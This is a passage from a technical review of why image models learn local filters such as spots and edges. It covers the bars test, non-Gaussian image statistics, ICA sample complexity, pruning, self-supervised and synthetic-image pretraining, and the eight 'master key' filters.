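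Krizhevsky saw a different order when he trained on photographs without whitening. Every filter first shrank to a point that copied a single pixel. Later the points dissolved and edge filters formed, often but not always near the same place. The point stage lasted long enough that he warned readers not to mistake it for the end of training.

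## Artificial images with known statistics: what makes a filter local

Nobody has a list of the parts that make up handwritten digits, so the claim that an RBM's features are those parts is hard to test. With artificial images, the researcher chooses the parts, or at least the statistics, and can check the learned filters against them. Researchers have also changed one statistic while holding others fixed to work out why so many models learn local filters.

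### The bars test

The standard test of this kind comes from a 1990 paper by Peter Földiák. Each image has 8 × 8 pixels. Each of the 16 rows and columns is a bar that appears with probability 1/8, so an image contains two bars on average. Where two bars cross, the pixel is no brighter than the rest of the bar. A model passes if it learns a separate unit for every bar.

Spratling (2006), in *Learning Image Components for Object Recognition*, identified bar detectors by a fixed rule instead of by eye. A unit counted as detecting a bar only if its weights on that bar added up to at least twice the total on any other row or column. Every weight on the bar also had to exceed the unit's average positive weight.

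Eight of the ten algorithms he compared were versions of non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which describes each image as a sum of components and allows no negative numbers. With 100 training images and 32 units, most of these did poorly, and many of the components they learned were random pieces of the bars. The other two algorithms were networks in which an active unit stops its preferred pixels from driving other units. They found 14.6 and 15.9 of the 16 bars on average.

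Overlap between bars is the main difficulty for NMF. Most versions improved considerably when Spratling let brightness add up where bars crossed, or put only parallel bars in each image. Most failed when he made the bars two pixels wide, so that neighbouring parallel bars shared half their pixels.

Two crossing bars, each one pixel wide, light up 15 pixels. An additive model can't reproduce this image even if its components are the true bars, because the strength that fits the other 14 pixels makes the crossing twice as bright as it should be. The error is smallest when each bar has a strength of 0.89, and it is then 5% of the image's total squared brightness. For crossing bars two pixels wide the error is 8%, and for overlapping parallel ones it is 11%. Fragments of bars can avoid some of this error, so the model's objective can favor fragments over whole bars.

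Extra constraints can make up for this, but they add their own assumptions. NMF found nearly all the bars, even the wide ones, when Spratling fixed how sparse each component had to be, but this constraint amounts to assuming that all the parts are about the same size. On images that mixed bars one pixel wide with bars nine pixels wide, no version of NMF was reliable, while the better of the two competitive networks found every bar in 18 of 25 trials.

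Models that use the maximum rule, in which the strongest component alone sets each pixel, can handle crossings. In *Maximal Causes for Non-linear Component Extraction* (2008), Lücke and Sahani tested three ways of training such a model on 500 images with ten possible bars. They measured the share of runs that found every bar and compared it with results from earlier papers.

| Method | Runs that found all ten bars |
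|---|---|
| Maximum rule, three training methods | 81%, 96%, over 99% |
| LOCOCODE, an autoencoder method from 1999 | 96% |
| Competitive model, trained without overlap | 69% |
| Noisy-or model, in which each active component may switch a pixel on | 27% |

Earlier researchers had also reported that ICA and principal component analysis extract only some of the bars.

A low score may come from the training procedure rather than the model. The 27% for noisy-or dates from 1995. *Evolutionary Variational Optimization of Generative Models* (2020) trained the same type of model with a different algorithm, on sets of 5,000 images, and recovered the bars accurately. The maximum model also often failed only narrowly, with two units learning the same bar and a third learning a blend of two. When it had 12 units instead of 10, every run succeeded.

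When every image contained at least three bars, none of the three training methods learned single bars. A model can apparently separate the parts only if some images contain very few of them, which nobody can guarantee for digits or photographs.

Shelton and colleagues tried their own maximum model on a harder version of the test, in which the bars varied in brightness and had noise added. The model recovered the bars, the noise level and the average number of bars. Their overlapping strokes are a fairer test, because the strokes hide one another and so follow neither model's rule exactly. The maximum model learned those strokes, and the additive model did not.

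With its weakest penalty, the additive model reconstructed the patches with a mean squared error of only 1.8. The noise in the patches had a variance of 625, so the model was almost certainly reproducing the noise along with the strokes. With a penalty strong enough to make it as sparse as the maximum model, the additive model had a higher error than the maximum model.

As a control, Shelton and colleagues confined the maximum model's coefficients to a narrow range. The error rose significantly, but the components still looked like strokes, so the maximum rule probably matters more than flexible coefficients for finding the parts.

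They got the same pattern on patches from a photograph of underbrush, where the additive model learned nothing that resembled an edge. This is surprising because additive sparse coding is known for learning edges from photographs. Shelton and colleagues describe whitening for another set of photographs but not for this one, which may explain the difference.

### Why Gaussian images leave the choice of filter open

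The bars test checks whether a model can find the parts that make up its images. Every bar runs right across the image, so the test doesn't explain why a model should prefer a small spot or a short edge to a pattern that covers everything. That preference depends on the shape of the data's distribution.

Suppose the images are whitened and Gaussian. The probability density of an image x is then proportional to e^(−‖x‖²/2), which depends only on the length of x, not its direction. Every filter of length 1 therefore gives outputs with exactly the same bell curve, whether the filter is a blob, an edge, a grating or random noise. A training objective that depends only on the outputs does not favor one over another.

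Without whitening, Gaussian images with the same statistics at every position have preferred directions, but these are waves that span the whole image, like the principal components of photographs.

Non-Gaussian pixels break the tie. A convenient measure is excess kurtosis, which for values with mean zero is the average fourth power divided by the squared variance, minus 3. It is zero for a Gaussian, negative for values that are all about equally far from zero, and positive when most values are small and a few are very large. If the pixels are independent, with variance 1 and excess kurtosis κ, the output of a filter w of length 1 has an excess kurtosis of

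κ Σᵢ wᵢ⁴.

If each pixel is −1 or 1 with equal chance, κ = −2 for each pixel. A filter with all its weight on one pixel therefore has an output with κ = −2. Dividing the weight equally between two pixels gives κ = −1, and dividing it equally among 100 gives κ = −0.02, so the output is almost Gaussian. The more local the filter, the less Gaussian its output, so a method that selects filters for non-Gaussian outputs, such as ICA, will learn local filters from these images.

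The sum in this formula is also called the inverse participation ratio, a common measure of how local a filter is. For a filter of any norm, the ratio is Σwᵢ⁴ / (Σwᵢ²)², which is 1 for a single pixel and 1/N for N equal weights. The p that Tubiana and Monasson measured in their RBM is 1/(N × this ratio).

### Turning up the sharpness

Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, made images in which one number controls how far the pixels are from Gaussian. They start from a blurry Gaussian image z, in which the correlation between two pixels fades with distance over a length ξ. Each pixel then becomes

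x = ψ(gz) / Z(g), with ψ(u) = erf(u/√2).

The function ψ is nearly straight around zero and levels off at −1 and 1. The gain g sets how much of this curve the pixel values cover, and Z(g) keeps the pixel variance at 1. With g = 0.1, values of 1 and 2 in z become pixels of 1.00 and 2.00, so the image stays almost Gaussian. With g = 3, both become 1.18. At high gain the image is nearly two-tone, with sharp edges between light and dark regions.

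Ingrosso and Goldt used labels to train a network with 100 hidden units to sort images of 28 × 28 pixels into two classes, one with a correlation length of a tenth of the image's width and one with a fifth. It classified more than 98% of the images correctly. About half the units, which responded to the longer correlations, developed small local filters, although nothing in the training rewarded small filters. The other half developed mixtures of waves covering the whole image. In further experiments, the local filters together covered the image.

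For comparison, the researchers replaced each class with Gaussian images that had the same covariance, and none of the filters became local. Correlations between pairs of pixels were identical in the two experiments, so they cannot account for the local filters. Accuracy on the Gaussian images was only slightly lower, so two networks can do nearly equally well on tasks with the same pairwise statistics even when their filters look completely different.

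The local filters formed late. Early in training, the network had the same error on both kinds of image, as if it were using only pairwise correlations. The errors began to differ at about the time the filters became local. *Learning Beyond the Gaussian Data* (2026) also describes networks that learn the moments of their data one after another, for both real and synthetic data.

To find the cause, Ingrosso and Goldt simplified the network to a single neuron. Apart from the averaging over the two classes, its filter changes according to

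dw/dt = αCw + βΔT[w, w, w].

C is the covariance matrix, and α depends on the current weights. ΔT is the fourth-order cumulant, the part of the average product of four pixels that their pairwise correlations do not explain. It is zero for Gaussian images. With both terms, the filter became more local as the gain increased. When the researchers removed the ΔT term, the filter did not become local at any gain.

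ΔT can also be written as a sum of patterns, much as a covariance matrix can be broken down into principal components. At high gain these patterns are local, whereas the principal components are waves. When the researchers varied ξ, the learned filter's width closely followed the leading pattern's width.

### Which kind of non-Gaussian?

In *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, Leon Lufkin, Andrew Saxe and Erin Grant worked out which departures from a Gaussian have this effect. They kept the labelled task and analysed a single rectified linear neuron with no bias. For large images, early in training,

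(2/τ) dw/dt = φ(r) − (Σ₀ + Σ₁)w.

Σ₀ and Σ₁ are the covariance matrices of the two classes, and τ sets the speed of learning. The vector r holds the correlation of each pixel with w·x, measured on the class with longer correlations. The second term depends only on pairwise statistics and mainly keeps the weights from growing too large. The shape of the filter therefore depends on φ, which acts on each pixel's correlation separately.

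For Gaussian pixels, φ is the straight line φ(r) = 0.80r, while for pixels of −1 and 1 it curves upwards. A pixel with a correlation of 0.1 gets a push of 0.08 in both cases, but at a correlation of 0.8 the push is 0.64 for Gaussian pixels and 0.82 for pixels of −1 and 1. The extra growth goes to the pixels that already influence the neuron most. Since neighbouring pixels are correlated, they gain together, and the weights in one small region outgrow the rest. If φ curves downwards instead, strong regions lose their advantage and the weights spread out.

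The direction of the curve depends mostly on the excess kurtosis of the individual pixels. Lufkin and colleagues conclude that the neuron learns a local filter if the excess kurtosis is sufficiently negative, and does not if it is sufficiently positive. They assume that distant pixels are nearly independent, that the statistics are the same everywhere, and that swapping light and dark doesn't change them.

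This rule rests on an approximation rather than a full proof, but the simulations support it well. With two families of images and 30 random starting points, the participation ratio was near its maximum of 1 when the excess kurtosis was negative and near zero when it was positive. In 26 of 28 runs on two-tone images, the equation predicted the exact pixel where the filter would peak. Small networks of ten units broadly followed the same rule, though some units kept wave-like filters when the output weights could also change.

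Non-Gaussian images don't always produce local filters. Multiplying each Gaussian image by a random overall contrast can give the pixels very large excess kurtosis, but after whitening, the data still look the same in every direction, as Gaussian data do. Lufkin and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, their neuron learns a wave on any data with this symmetry after whitening. In three simulations, a fitted sine wave or constant matched the learned filter to within 10%.

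Unlike stroke and edge detectors, none of their filters preferred an orientation. The theory therefore explains why a filter is small, but not why it is long and thin. When the researchers passed the images through a centre-surround filter before training, the learned filters did have separate light and dark regions, but the researchers could not analyse this case mathematically.

They have not tested the condition on photographs either, and whitening may complicate it. Most pixels in a whitened photograph are close to zero and a few are large, which usually gives a positive excess kurtosis. Taken at face value, the condition predicts that a neuron trained on this task would not learn local filters from such images.

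### How many images it takes

A method may fail to find a non-Gaussian direction simply because it has too little data. Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025), in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, calculated how much ICA needs. Their artificial data, which have no labels, contain a single hidden direction v:

x = S(√β ν v + z).

Here z is Gaussian noise in d dimensions, ν is −1 or 1 at random, and β sets the strength of the signal. Before whitening, the variance along v is 1 + β, so principal component analysis could find v. The matrix S whitens the data, which removes this difference in variance. After that, v differs from other directions only because the data's distribution along it is non-Gaussian.

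ICA must start from a random guess, whose overlap with v is typically about 1/√d. For patches of 12 × 12 pixels, d is 144 and the overlap is about 1/12. The leading term in the objective grows with the fourth power of the overlap, so it starts at about 1/21,000 of its final size. Sampling noise hides this term unless the algorithm averages over a great many images.

Ricci and colleagues proved that FastICA, the most popular ICA algorithm, needs on the order of d⁴ images to get past this stage, while the best efficient methods need about d². With d = 144, ignoring constant factors, that is 430 million images compared with 21,000. Stochastic gradient descent, the method used to train most neural networks, does better than FastICA. It can succeed with about d² images if the researcher smooths the objective to suit the data.

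FastICA learns more easily from photographs than from this model. On patches from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it made no progress when the number of patches was proportional to d, but it found a non-Gaussian direction with about d² patches. Ricci and colleagues attribute this to photographs being so strongly non-Gaussian. Ingrosso and Goldt likewise found that the leading patterns of ΔT became local only when they estimated ΔT from enough images. A model's filters may therefore look like noise because it had too few training images.

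### Gaussian copies of photographs

Redman, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields*, repeated the Gaussian comparison with real photographs. They trained fully connected networks to classify ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, again with labels. They then pruned the networks in rounds. In each round, they removed the 30% of remaining weights closest to zero, reset the others to their values from early in training, and trained the networks again. After ten rounds, 97.2% of the weights were gone.

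On the photographs, the connections that survived in each first-layer unit formed small, compact regions. Redman and colleagues then made a Gaussian copy of the dataset, with the same mean and covariance but no sharp edges. On this copy, the same procedure left connections scattered over the image with no visible structure, and their measured width was much greater. Three separately trained networks gave consistent results. The pictures show which weights survived but not their values, so they are evidence of where the filters are, not of whether they resemble blobs or edges.

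The outputs of the first-layer units also became less Gaussian with each round. Removing the same number of weights in a single step had a weaker effect, and removing them at random had no such effect. Redman and colleagues propose a feedback loop in which less Gaussian outputs make the filters more local, which in turn makes the outputs even less Gaussian.

The comparison with the Gaussian copy shows that this kind of pruning needs non-Gaussian images to find local filters. The loop is harder to establish because, by the formula for independent pixels, any filter that becomes more local gives less Gaussian outputs. The change in the outputs could therefore be a by-product of the pruning rather than a cause of it.

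Unpruned networks show a similar change. Ricci and colleagues followed three convolutional networks, which apply each small filter at every position in the image, as the networks learned to classify labelled ImageNet photographs. The excess kurtosis of their first-layer outputs rose sharply between 1,000 and 10,000 training steps. Gabor-like filters appeared at the same time in AlexNet, the only one of the three whose filters the paper shows.

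### The same filters from different objectives

If a training method treats all directions in pixel space alike, then local filters are evidence that the images are non-Gaussian in a way that differs between directions. But clearly non-Gaussian images do not always produce local filters. Lufkin and colleagues obtained wave-like filters from images with an excess kurtosis of 3.28. When they ran FastICA on images with an even higher excess kurtosis of 7.66, it learned local filters, because ICA is sensitive to any departure from a Gaussian, whatever its sign. The training objective therefore determines which kinds of structure can make a filter local.

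Inferring the objective from a local filter is much harder, because ICA learns such filters without labels and the networks of Ingrosso and Goldt learned them with labels. Locality alone also doesn't distinguish pruning from ICA, but a closer comparison might, since Redman and colleagues found that the local patterns from the two methods differ in detail.

Some methods also have features that favour local filters. *Self-Supervised Learning of Local Predictive Directions as a Neural Computation* (2026) trains units on unlabelled naturalistic stimuli to pick out what predicts the near future. The units' filters are small, with a centre and an opposing surround, like those of cells in the retina. Earlier explanations of such cells relied on saving energy, which is not part of this objective. The filters are local because of a constraint against negative values, combined with the short-range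 correlations in natural images.

Spratling notes that one version of NMF learns either local or global features from the same photographs of faces, depending on how sparse the researcher requires the components to be. Some of the local features roughly match parts of a face, but others are arbitrary blobs, much like the fragments of bars that NMF learned when it failed the bars test.

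## Larger unsupervised networks: colour blobs, edges and training without photographs

When a fully connected model has small filters, it has learned them from its data. In a convolutional network, researchers fix the filter size in advance, often at 7 × 7 or 11 × 11 pixels, and the network applies each filter across the image. The patterns inside these filters are therefore evidence of what the network has learned, but their small size is not. Many of these networks also take colour images, so a filter can be a patch of colour as well as an edge or a spot.

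### One filter for every position

Sharing a filter across positions changes which patterns are worth learning. Suppose a sparse coding model must represent edges at eight orientations and 25 positions in a patch. It needs 200 components, more than the 192 that Olshausen and Field trained. A convolutional model needs only eight filters because it can use each one at any position, so the rest of its filters are free for other shapes.

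The convolutional version of the sparse coding cost is

E = ½‖x − Σₖ dₖ ∗ sₖ‖² + λ Σₖ ‖sₖ‖₁.

Here x is a whole image or a large part of one, and dₖ is a small component. The coefficients sₖ for this component now form a map with one value for every position. Convolution, written ∗, puts a copy of the component at each position, multiplies it by the coefficient there and adds up the copies.

Researchers can also train components on separate patches and then apply them at every position, but Kavukcuoglu, Sermanet and colleagues (2010) point out in *Learning Convolutional Feature Hierarchies for Visual Recognition* that this gives a highly redundant code. With patches of 16 × 16 pixels, each pixel that is not near the border belongs to 256 overlapping patches. The model encodes each patch in isolation, so it describes the same edge repeatedly. In convolutional training, copies of a component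 at different positions compete with one another, as the units of a patch model do within a patch.

Training on patches gave mostly oriented edges. Convolutional training also gave centre-surround filters, corner detectors, cross detectors and gratings. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues report that these filters improved performance on several recognition and detection tasks when used in multi-stage networks. The improvement may have come from the more varied shapes, the less redundant code or both, since the training method changed both.

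The round filters fit Olshausen's finding that unoriented components appeared in larger patch models as they approached ten times over-complete. A convolutional model has one coefficient per filter at every pixel, so with 64 filters it is about 64 times over-complete on greyscale images. Convolution may therefore produce blobs for much the same reason, by allowing separate filters for shapes that a smaller model has to build out of edges.

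### DeepCluster: colour first, edges after preprocessing

In *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features*, Caron, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) trained a much larger network without human labels. Their method, DeepCluster, first runs every image through the network and sorts the outputs into groups with k-means, which puts each output in the group with the nearest average. It then trains the network to predict each image's group, as if the group were a label. After each pass through the data, it forms new groups from the improved outputs.

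The method can fail by putting nearly all the images in one group, because a network that gives every image the same answer would then almost always be right. To prevent this, Caron and colleagues split a randomly chosen group whenever another becomes empty, and draw training images equally from all groups. They trained AlexNet this way on the 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, without using the labels. The best results came from 10,000 groups, although ImageNet has only 1,000 classes.

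On raw colour images, most of the 96 first-layer filters captured only colour, which Caron and colleagues regard as little help in recognising objects. They therefore preprocessed the images with a fixed Sobel filter, which removes colour and measures how fast brightness changes from pixel to pixel. The learned filters then acted as edge detectors.

The Sobel step does part of the edge detection itself. Along a row of pixels, its basic operation has the weights (−1, 0, 1), which subtract the pixel on the left from the pixel on the right. If a learned filter then sums the result with the blob-shaped weights (1, 2, 1), the two steps together apply

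(−1, −2, 0, 2, 1)

to the original pixels, which is an edge detector. Even a plain blob in the learned layer would thus respond to edges in the photograph. As with whitening, a picture of the learned weights is only part of what the unit computes from the image.

Clustering may favour colour because photographs are easy to group by overall colour, and the network then has to predict those groups. But Caron and colleagues note that earlier researchers also had difficulty training unsupervised networks on raw images, so clustering may not be the only cause.

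### Local learning: mostly edges from the same kind of input

Grinberg and colleagues trained a network on raw colour patches from CIFAR-10, but most of its first-layer filters were black and white. They used a local learning rule, which changes a unit's weights without labels or error signals from later layers.

For each patch v, the rule ranks the units by their dot product with the patch. The weights w of the top unit change by

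ε[v − (w·v)w],

where ε is the learning rate. The first term moves the weights towards the patch. The second keeps their length at 1: if w already has length 1, the change is at right angles to it. One lower-ranked unit gets a small change in the opposite direction, which keeps the units from all learning the same pattern. The rest stay as they are.

The black-and-white filters responded to oriented edges, corners, the ends of bars, spots of light and more complicated shapes. A substantial minority of all the filters responded to colour, and these tended to be less oriented.

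The published pictures show every zero or negative weight as black. A spot with no surround therefore looks the same as a spot with an opposing surround, although the two filters respond differently to an evenly lit patch.

Grinberg and colleagues compare the two groups of filters with cells in the primate visual cortex. A stain for the enzyme cytochrome oxidase reveals regions that anatomists call blobs, where cells respond to colour and hardly at all to orientation. Between the blobs, cells respond to oriented changes in brightness. The researchers call their comparison metaphorical.

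To test the filters, Grinberg and colleagues kept them fixed and used labels only to train a classifier on top. They compared this with networks of similar size that learned all their weights from labels (end-to-end training). The table gives the percentage of test images each network classified correctly.

| Task | Fixed local filters | End-to-end |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one filter size | 72.2% | 72.9% |
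| CIFAR-10, several filter sizes | 76.6% | 77.4% |
| ImageNet at 32 × 32 pixels, first guess | 15.9% | 20.3% |
| ImageNet at 32 × 32 pixels, first five guesses | 30.0% | 37.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the network with fixed filters came within a percentage point of the accuracy of one trained end to end. On ImageNet, its top prediction was correct for about a fifth fewer images, though Grinberg and colleagues describe the result as only slightly worse.

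The two kinds of network differed in their units as well as their filters. The one with local filters scaled every patch to length 1 before taking its dot product with the filter, then raised positive results to a high power, 40 in the simplest network. At that power, a dot product of 0.95 gives an output of 0.13 and one of 0.8 gives 0.0001, so units respond almost only to patches that closely match their filters. The end-to-end networks used standard units without this scaling.

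Scaling each patch to length 1 can matter a great deal because it cancels a uniform shadow, whatever the filter looks like. When the researchers darkened about 80% of each CIFAR-10 test image to 0.3 of its brightness, the error of the network with local filters rose from about 23% to 28%, while the standard network's rose from about 23% to more than 50%. The CIFAR-10 results therefore show that local learning can produce useful filters, but not how much of the accuracy comes from the filters themselves.

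The local filters also looked much smoother than those from end-to-end training. On CIFAR-10, at least, this made little difference to accuracy.

### Noise and dead leaves, without labels

Networks can learn useful features without training on photographs. In *Learning to See by Looking at Noise*, Baradad, Wulff and colleagues (2021) trained networks on images generated by simple random processes. One process, called dead leaves, drops coloured shapes at random positions until they cover the image. Another makes noise with roughly the same balance of coarse and fine detail as photographs, and can also imitate other statistics of photographs, such as their colours.

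The researchers trained the network without labels, using a contrastive method. This method trains the network to give similar outputs for two altered crops of the same image and dissimilar outputs for different images. The researchers then froze the network and trained a linear classifier on its outputs, using labelled photographs. The table shows the accuracy of these classifiers for ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network. ImageNet-100 is a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes.

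| Images used to train the network | ImageNet | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 67.5% | 86.1% |
| Photographs of places | 55.6% | 76.0% |
| Four kinds of artificial image combined | 40.1% | 60.7% |
| Images from an untrained generator network | 38.1% | 58.7% |
| Noise with natural detail, colour and texture statistics | 35.3% | 56.0% |
| Fractals | 23.9% | 44.1% |
| Dead leaves | 20.0% | 38.3% |
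| None (random weights) | 4.4% | 10.8% |

All the artificial images gave far better features than random weights, though none matched photographs. The ranking of the artificial images depends partly on the network. With a smaller network based on AlexNet, dead leaves of mixed shapes scored 39% on ImageNet-100 and fractals scored 33%.

The smaller network also learned useful features from images without sharp edges. It scored 31% on ImageNet-100 after training on roughly Gaussian noise that matched only the balance of coarse and fine detail, compared with 21% for random weights. Ingrosso and Goldt found that Gaussian images do not lead a fully connected network to local filters, but this obstacle does not arise in a convolutional network because its filters are already small.

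Adding more varied colours to the noise raised accuracy from 31% to 37%, and adding texture statistics raised it to 40%. Datasets with colours closer to ImageNet's also tended to give better accuracy. Colour may therefore be more useful for recognising objects than Caron and colleagues suggest, at least in contrastive training.

Baradad and colleagues visualise units in the third and fifth convolutional layers, not the first-layer filters. Their pictures still show that the training images affect what a network responds to. After training on dead-leaves images made only of upright squares, the units responded only to horizontal and vertical structure.

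The first-layer filters learned from dead leaves images would be worth examining, because the shapes in these images hide one another and the researcher can control how much. Bornschein and colleagues attributed round receptive fields to such occlusion.

### Fractals, with labels from a formula

Kataoka, Okayasu and colleagues (2021), in *Pre-training without Natural Images*, did publish first-layer filters from a network trained without photographs. They used fractals, patterns that repeat at different scales. To draw one, they start from a point and repeatedly apply

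x → Ax + e,

picking the matrix A and the shift e at random each time from a fixed set of two to eight pairs. Each new point adds a small mark to a black background.

Each set of pairs defines a category, and slightly changing its parameters gives 1,000 different images of that category. The network learns to predict the category, so the training is supervised, but the labels come from the formula rather than from people.

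The first-layer filters of the resulting ResNet-50 clearly differed from those of networks trained on photographs, whether with human labels or with DeepCluster. Kataoka and colleagues do not classify or measure the shapes, so it is unclear whether the filters learned from fractals should count as blobs, strokes or edges. To see how well the whole network transferred to photographs, they continued training all its weights on labelled photographs.

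| First stage of training | Labels in that stage | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 87.6% | 62.7% |
| Photographs | DeepCluster groups | 89.9% | 66.9% |
| Fractals | DeepCluster groups | 83.1% | 57.0% |
| Fractals, 1,000 categories | From the formula | 93.4% | 75.7% |
| Fractals, 10,000 categories | From the formula | 94.1% | 77.3% |
| ImageNet photographs | From people | 96.8% | 84.6% |

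The labels mattered as much as the images. Fractals with labels from the formula gave better results than photographs with DeepCluster groups, but fractals with DeepCluster groups gave worse results than no first stage. The success of fractals is therefore mostly evidence about supervised training with labels generated by a formula. Fractals also did worse than no first stage on the full ImageNet, where a network reached 71.5% after training on 10,000 fractal categories, compared with 76.1% without them.

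Later layers can use these unusual filters to classify photographs. When Kataoka and colleagues froze the first layer after fractal training and retrained the rest, accuracy fell from 93.4% to 92.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.7% to 72.2% on CIFAR-100. Freezing all the convolutional layers reduced accuracy to 49.4% and 24.7%. Measuring how much the fractals contributed would require a comparison with a frozen random first layer.

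*Pre-training without Natural Images* used a million fractals in its basic dataset. *Scaling Backwards* (2024) later reported equal or better results with 1,000 images.

The evidence on colour is mixed here too. Kataoka and colleagues found little difference between training on grey and coloured fractals. *Can Vision Transformers Learn without Natural Images?* (2021) reports that a different type of network, the vision transformer, learned colour-related features when trained on coloured fractals.

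### Eight shapes in place of thousands

Recent work on depthwise-separable networks trained with labels suggests that a few simple shapes may be enough. These networks split each convolution into two steps. First, a small filter processes each channel (one of the parallel images that make up a layer's output), and then a second step mixes the channels at each position. Because spatial filtering is separate from mixing, researchers can view the spatial filters in every layer as single-channel pictures.

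In 2025, Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues proposed in *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis* that such networks converge on the same general-purpose filters whatever their data or task. They trained one network on ImageNet's man-made objects, copied its spatial filters into a new network, and kept them fixed while training the rest of that network on natural objects. The new network reached 86.9% accuracy, the same as a network that learned its own filters. Shuffling the copied filters between layers lowered accuracy only to 86.2%.

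All the networks in these experiments learned from labels. The follow-up, *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs* (Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues, 2025), has the same limitation, although its search for a small set of shapes is partly unsupervised. Its 7 × 7 filters came from trained ImageNet classifiers, including ConvNeXt V2 models. Some of these classifiers had first learned without labels to fill in hidden parts of images, but all of them were then trained with labels.

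The search had four steps:

1. Train an autoencoder to compress each filter to a single number and reconstruct it.
2. Decode 50 evenly spaced numbers into 50 candidate filters.
3. Replace every filter f in a trained network with the closest match of the form af′ + b, where f′ is a candidate and a and b are numbers.
4. Remove the candidates one at a time, always choosing the one whose loss hurts classification accuracy least.

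Accuracy dropped sharply once fewer than about eight candidates remained. A second search among close variants of the best ten also ended with eight. Labels therefore influenced the result twice, through the networks that supplied the filters and through the accuracy test that selected the candidates.

Two of the eight filters are local blob detectors, one a small smooth spot and the other a spot with a weak opposing surround. Two more are edge detectors, one for horizontal changes in brightness and one for vertical changes. The other four are much finer, and Babaiee and colleagues compare them to differences between neighbouring pixels. None of the eight is a long stroke or a grating with several stripes.

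The name "difference" fits some of the four filters better than others. One filter has a weight of 0.94 on the pixel just below the centre and −0.23 on the centre, whereas a pure difference would give the two pixels equal and opposite weights. The lower pixel accounts for about 88% of the sum of squared weights, so this filter mostly shifts its input by one pixel, with a little subtraction.

The two larger edge detectors fit their description better. Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiassari (2025), in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, modelled all eight filters as a Gaussian blur, followed in most cases by differences between pixels. In theory, the spread of a smoothed derivative's weights, measured as a variance, is twice as large across the edge as along it. The measured ratios for the two detectors are 2.08 and 2.05. For the smooth spot, the two variances are almost equal, at 2.38 and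 2.36. Networks that used the idealised shapes classified ImageNet images almost as well as networks that used the eight learned filters.

There is a simple reason why two edge orientations can be enough. The derivative of a blurred image in any direction θ is

cos θ × (horizontal derivative) + sin θ × (vertical derivative),

so a later mixing step can make a diagonal edge detector by adding the two outputs with weights of 0.71. A missing orientation in the filter pictures does not mean that the network cannot detect it.

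To test whether the eight filters were enough, Babaiee and colleagues trained new networks with the spatial filters frozen to these shapes, except for a learnable offset. All the networks in the table were trained to classify ImageNet images using labels, but those in the middle column were first trained to fill in hidden parts of images.

| Network | Learned filters | Learned filters, with unlabelled first stage | Eight frozen filters |
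|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 Pico | 79.7% | 80.3% | 80.2% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | 82.5% | 82.9% | 82.7% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Base | 84.3% | 84.9% | 84.6% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Large | 84.5% | 85.8% | 85.4% |
| HorNet Tiny | 82.3% | Not tested | 81.8% |

The eight frozen filters did especially well with little data. Trained on 3,680 pictures of cats and dogs, a small ConvNeXt reached 66.4% accuracy with the frozen filters and 36.3% when it learned its own filters. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the learned filters did slightly better, reaching 96.9% against 96.3%.

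This is strong evidence that eight shapes are sufficient. The evidence that trained networks converge on them is weaker. Replacing the filters of trained ConvNeXt V2 models with the eight shapes, without further training, lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 7.2 percentage points, so the original filters contained details that those networks used.

Replacing the filters with eight random ones reduced accuracy to about 0.1%, so the eight shapes are much closer to the originals than random filters are. We can infer little from this about how useful random filters would be to a network trained with them in place.

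The eight shapes also differ from the first-layer filters of DeepCluster or an RBM in their input. Babaiee and colleagues took them from every layer, and in ConvNeXt an ordinary convolution processes the pixels before the first depthwise filter. So a spot among the eight is a spot in a channel of intermediate values, which may not correspond to a spot in the photograph.

### Patch filters in vision transformers

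Vision transformers apply their first-layer filters to a grid of non-overlapping patches, usually 14 × 14 or 16 × 16 pixels. If an edge moves five pixels to the right within a patch, the filter that matched it is not applied five pixels to the right. Shifted copies of a filter are therefore useful again, as they were for sparse coding on separate patches, and using filters for varied shapes has less of an advantage than in a convolutional network.

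Nordström and colleagues, who noticed the difference between the patch filters of DINOv2 and DeiT III, also built transformers with symmetry constraints on their patch filters. One eighth of the filters must stay the same under every quarter turn and mirror reflection. Such a filter can be a spot, a ring or an upright cross, but not an edge with a single orientation. Half of the filters change under rotation in the same way as a pair of horizontal and vertical edge detectors.

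These constraints rule out many patterns that an ordinary transformer could learn, and the later layers have symmetry constraints too. The networks still matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary ones, whether trained with labels or with DINOv2's unlabelled method, and the largest needed about 40% fewer calculations. The design fixed the proportions of symmetric and oriented patterns in these first layers before training began, so a count of their spots and edges would partly reflect that choice.

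## Random filters and random labels: does the look of the first layer matter?

Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, found that convolutional networks did no worse when they had to keep random first-layer filters, and did not learn different filters when trained on meaningless labels. Both results are evidence against the idea that first-layer filters show what a network needs to recognise images. The networks in the study learned from labels, so the results apply only partly to unsupervised models. Experiments on unsupervised models suggest that random filters do not reduce accuracy in some networks and reduce it by about five percentage points in others.

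### The energy profile

Filters are hard to compare one by one, because two networks can learn the same set in a different order or at a different strength. Chowers and Weiss compare whole sets instead. They take the principal components of the image patches, u₁, u₂ and so on, each with length 1, and measure how strongly the filters respond to each of them. For K filters,

eᵢ² = (1/K) Σₖ (wₖ·uᵢ)².

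The values e₁, e₂, … are the energy profile of the set. The leading components of photographs are smooth and the last ones are fine-grained, so the profile shows how sensitive the first layer is to coarse, medium and fine detail. Chowers and Weiss compare two networks by correlating the networks' profiles.

Most of their measurements come from VGG11, a standard 11-layer network. Its first-layer filters cover 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, so each profile has 27 values. ResNet18 is another standard network, and CelebA is a collection of face photographs.

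| Profiles compared | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11, different random starts | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| VGG11, different numbers of filters | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
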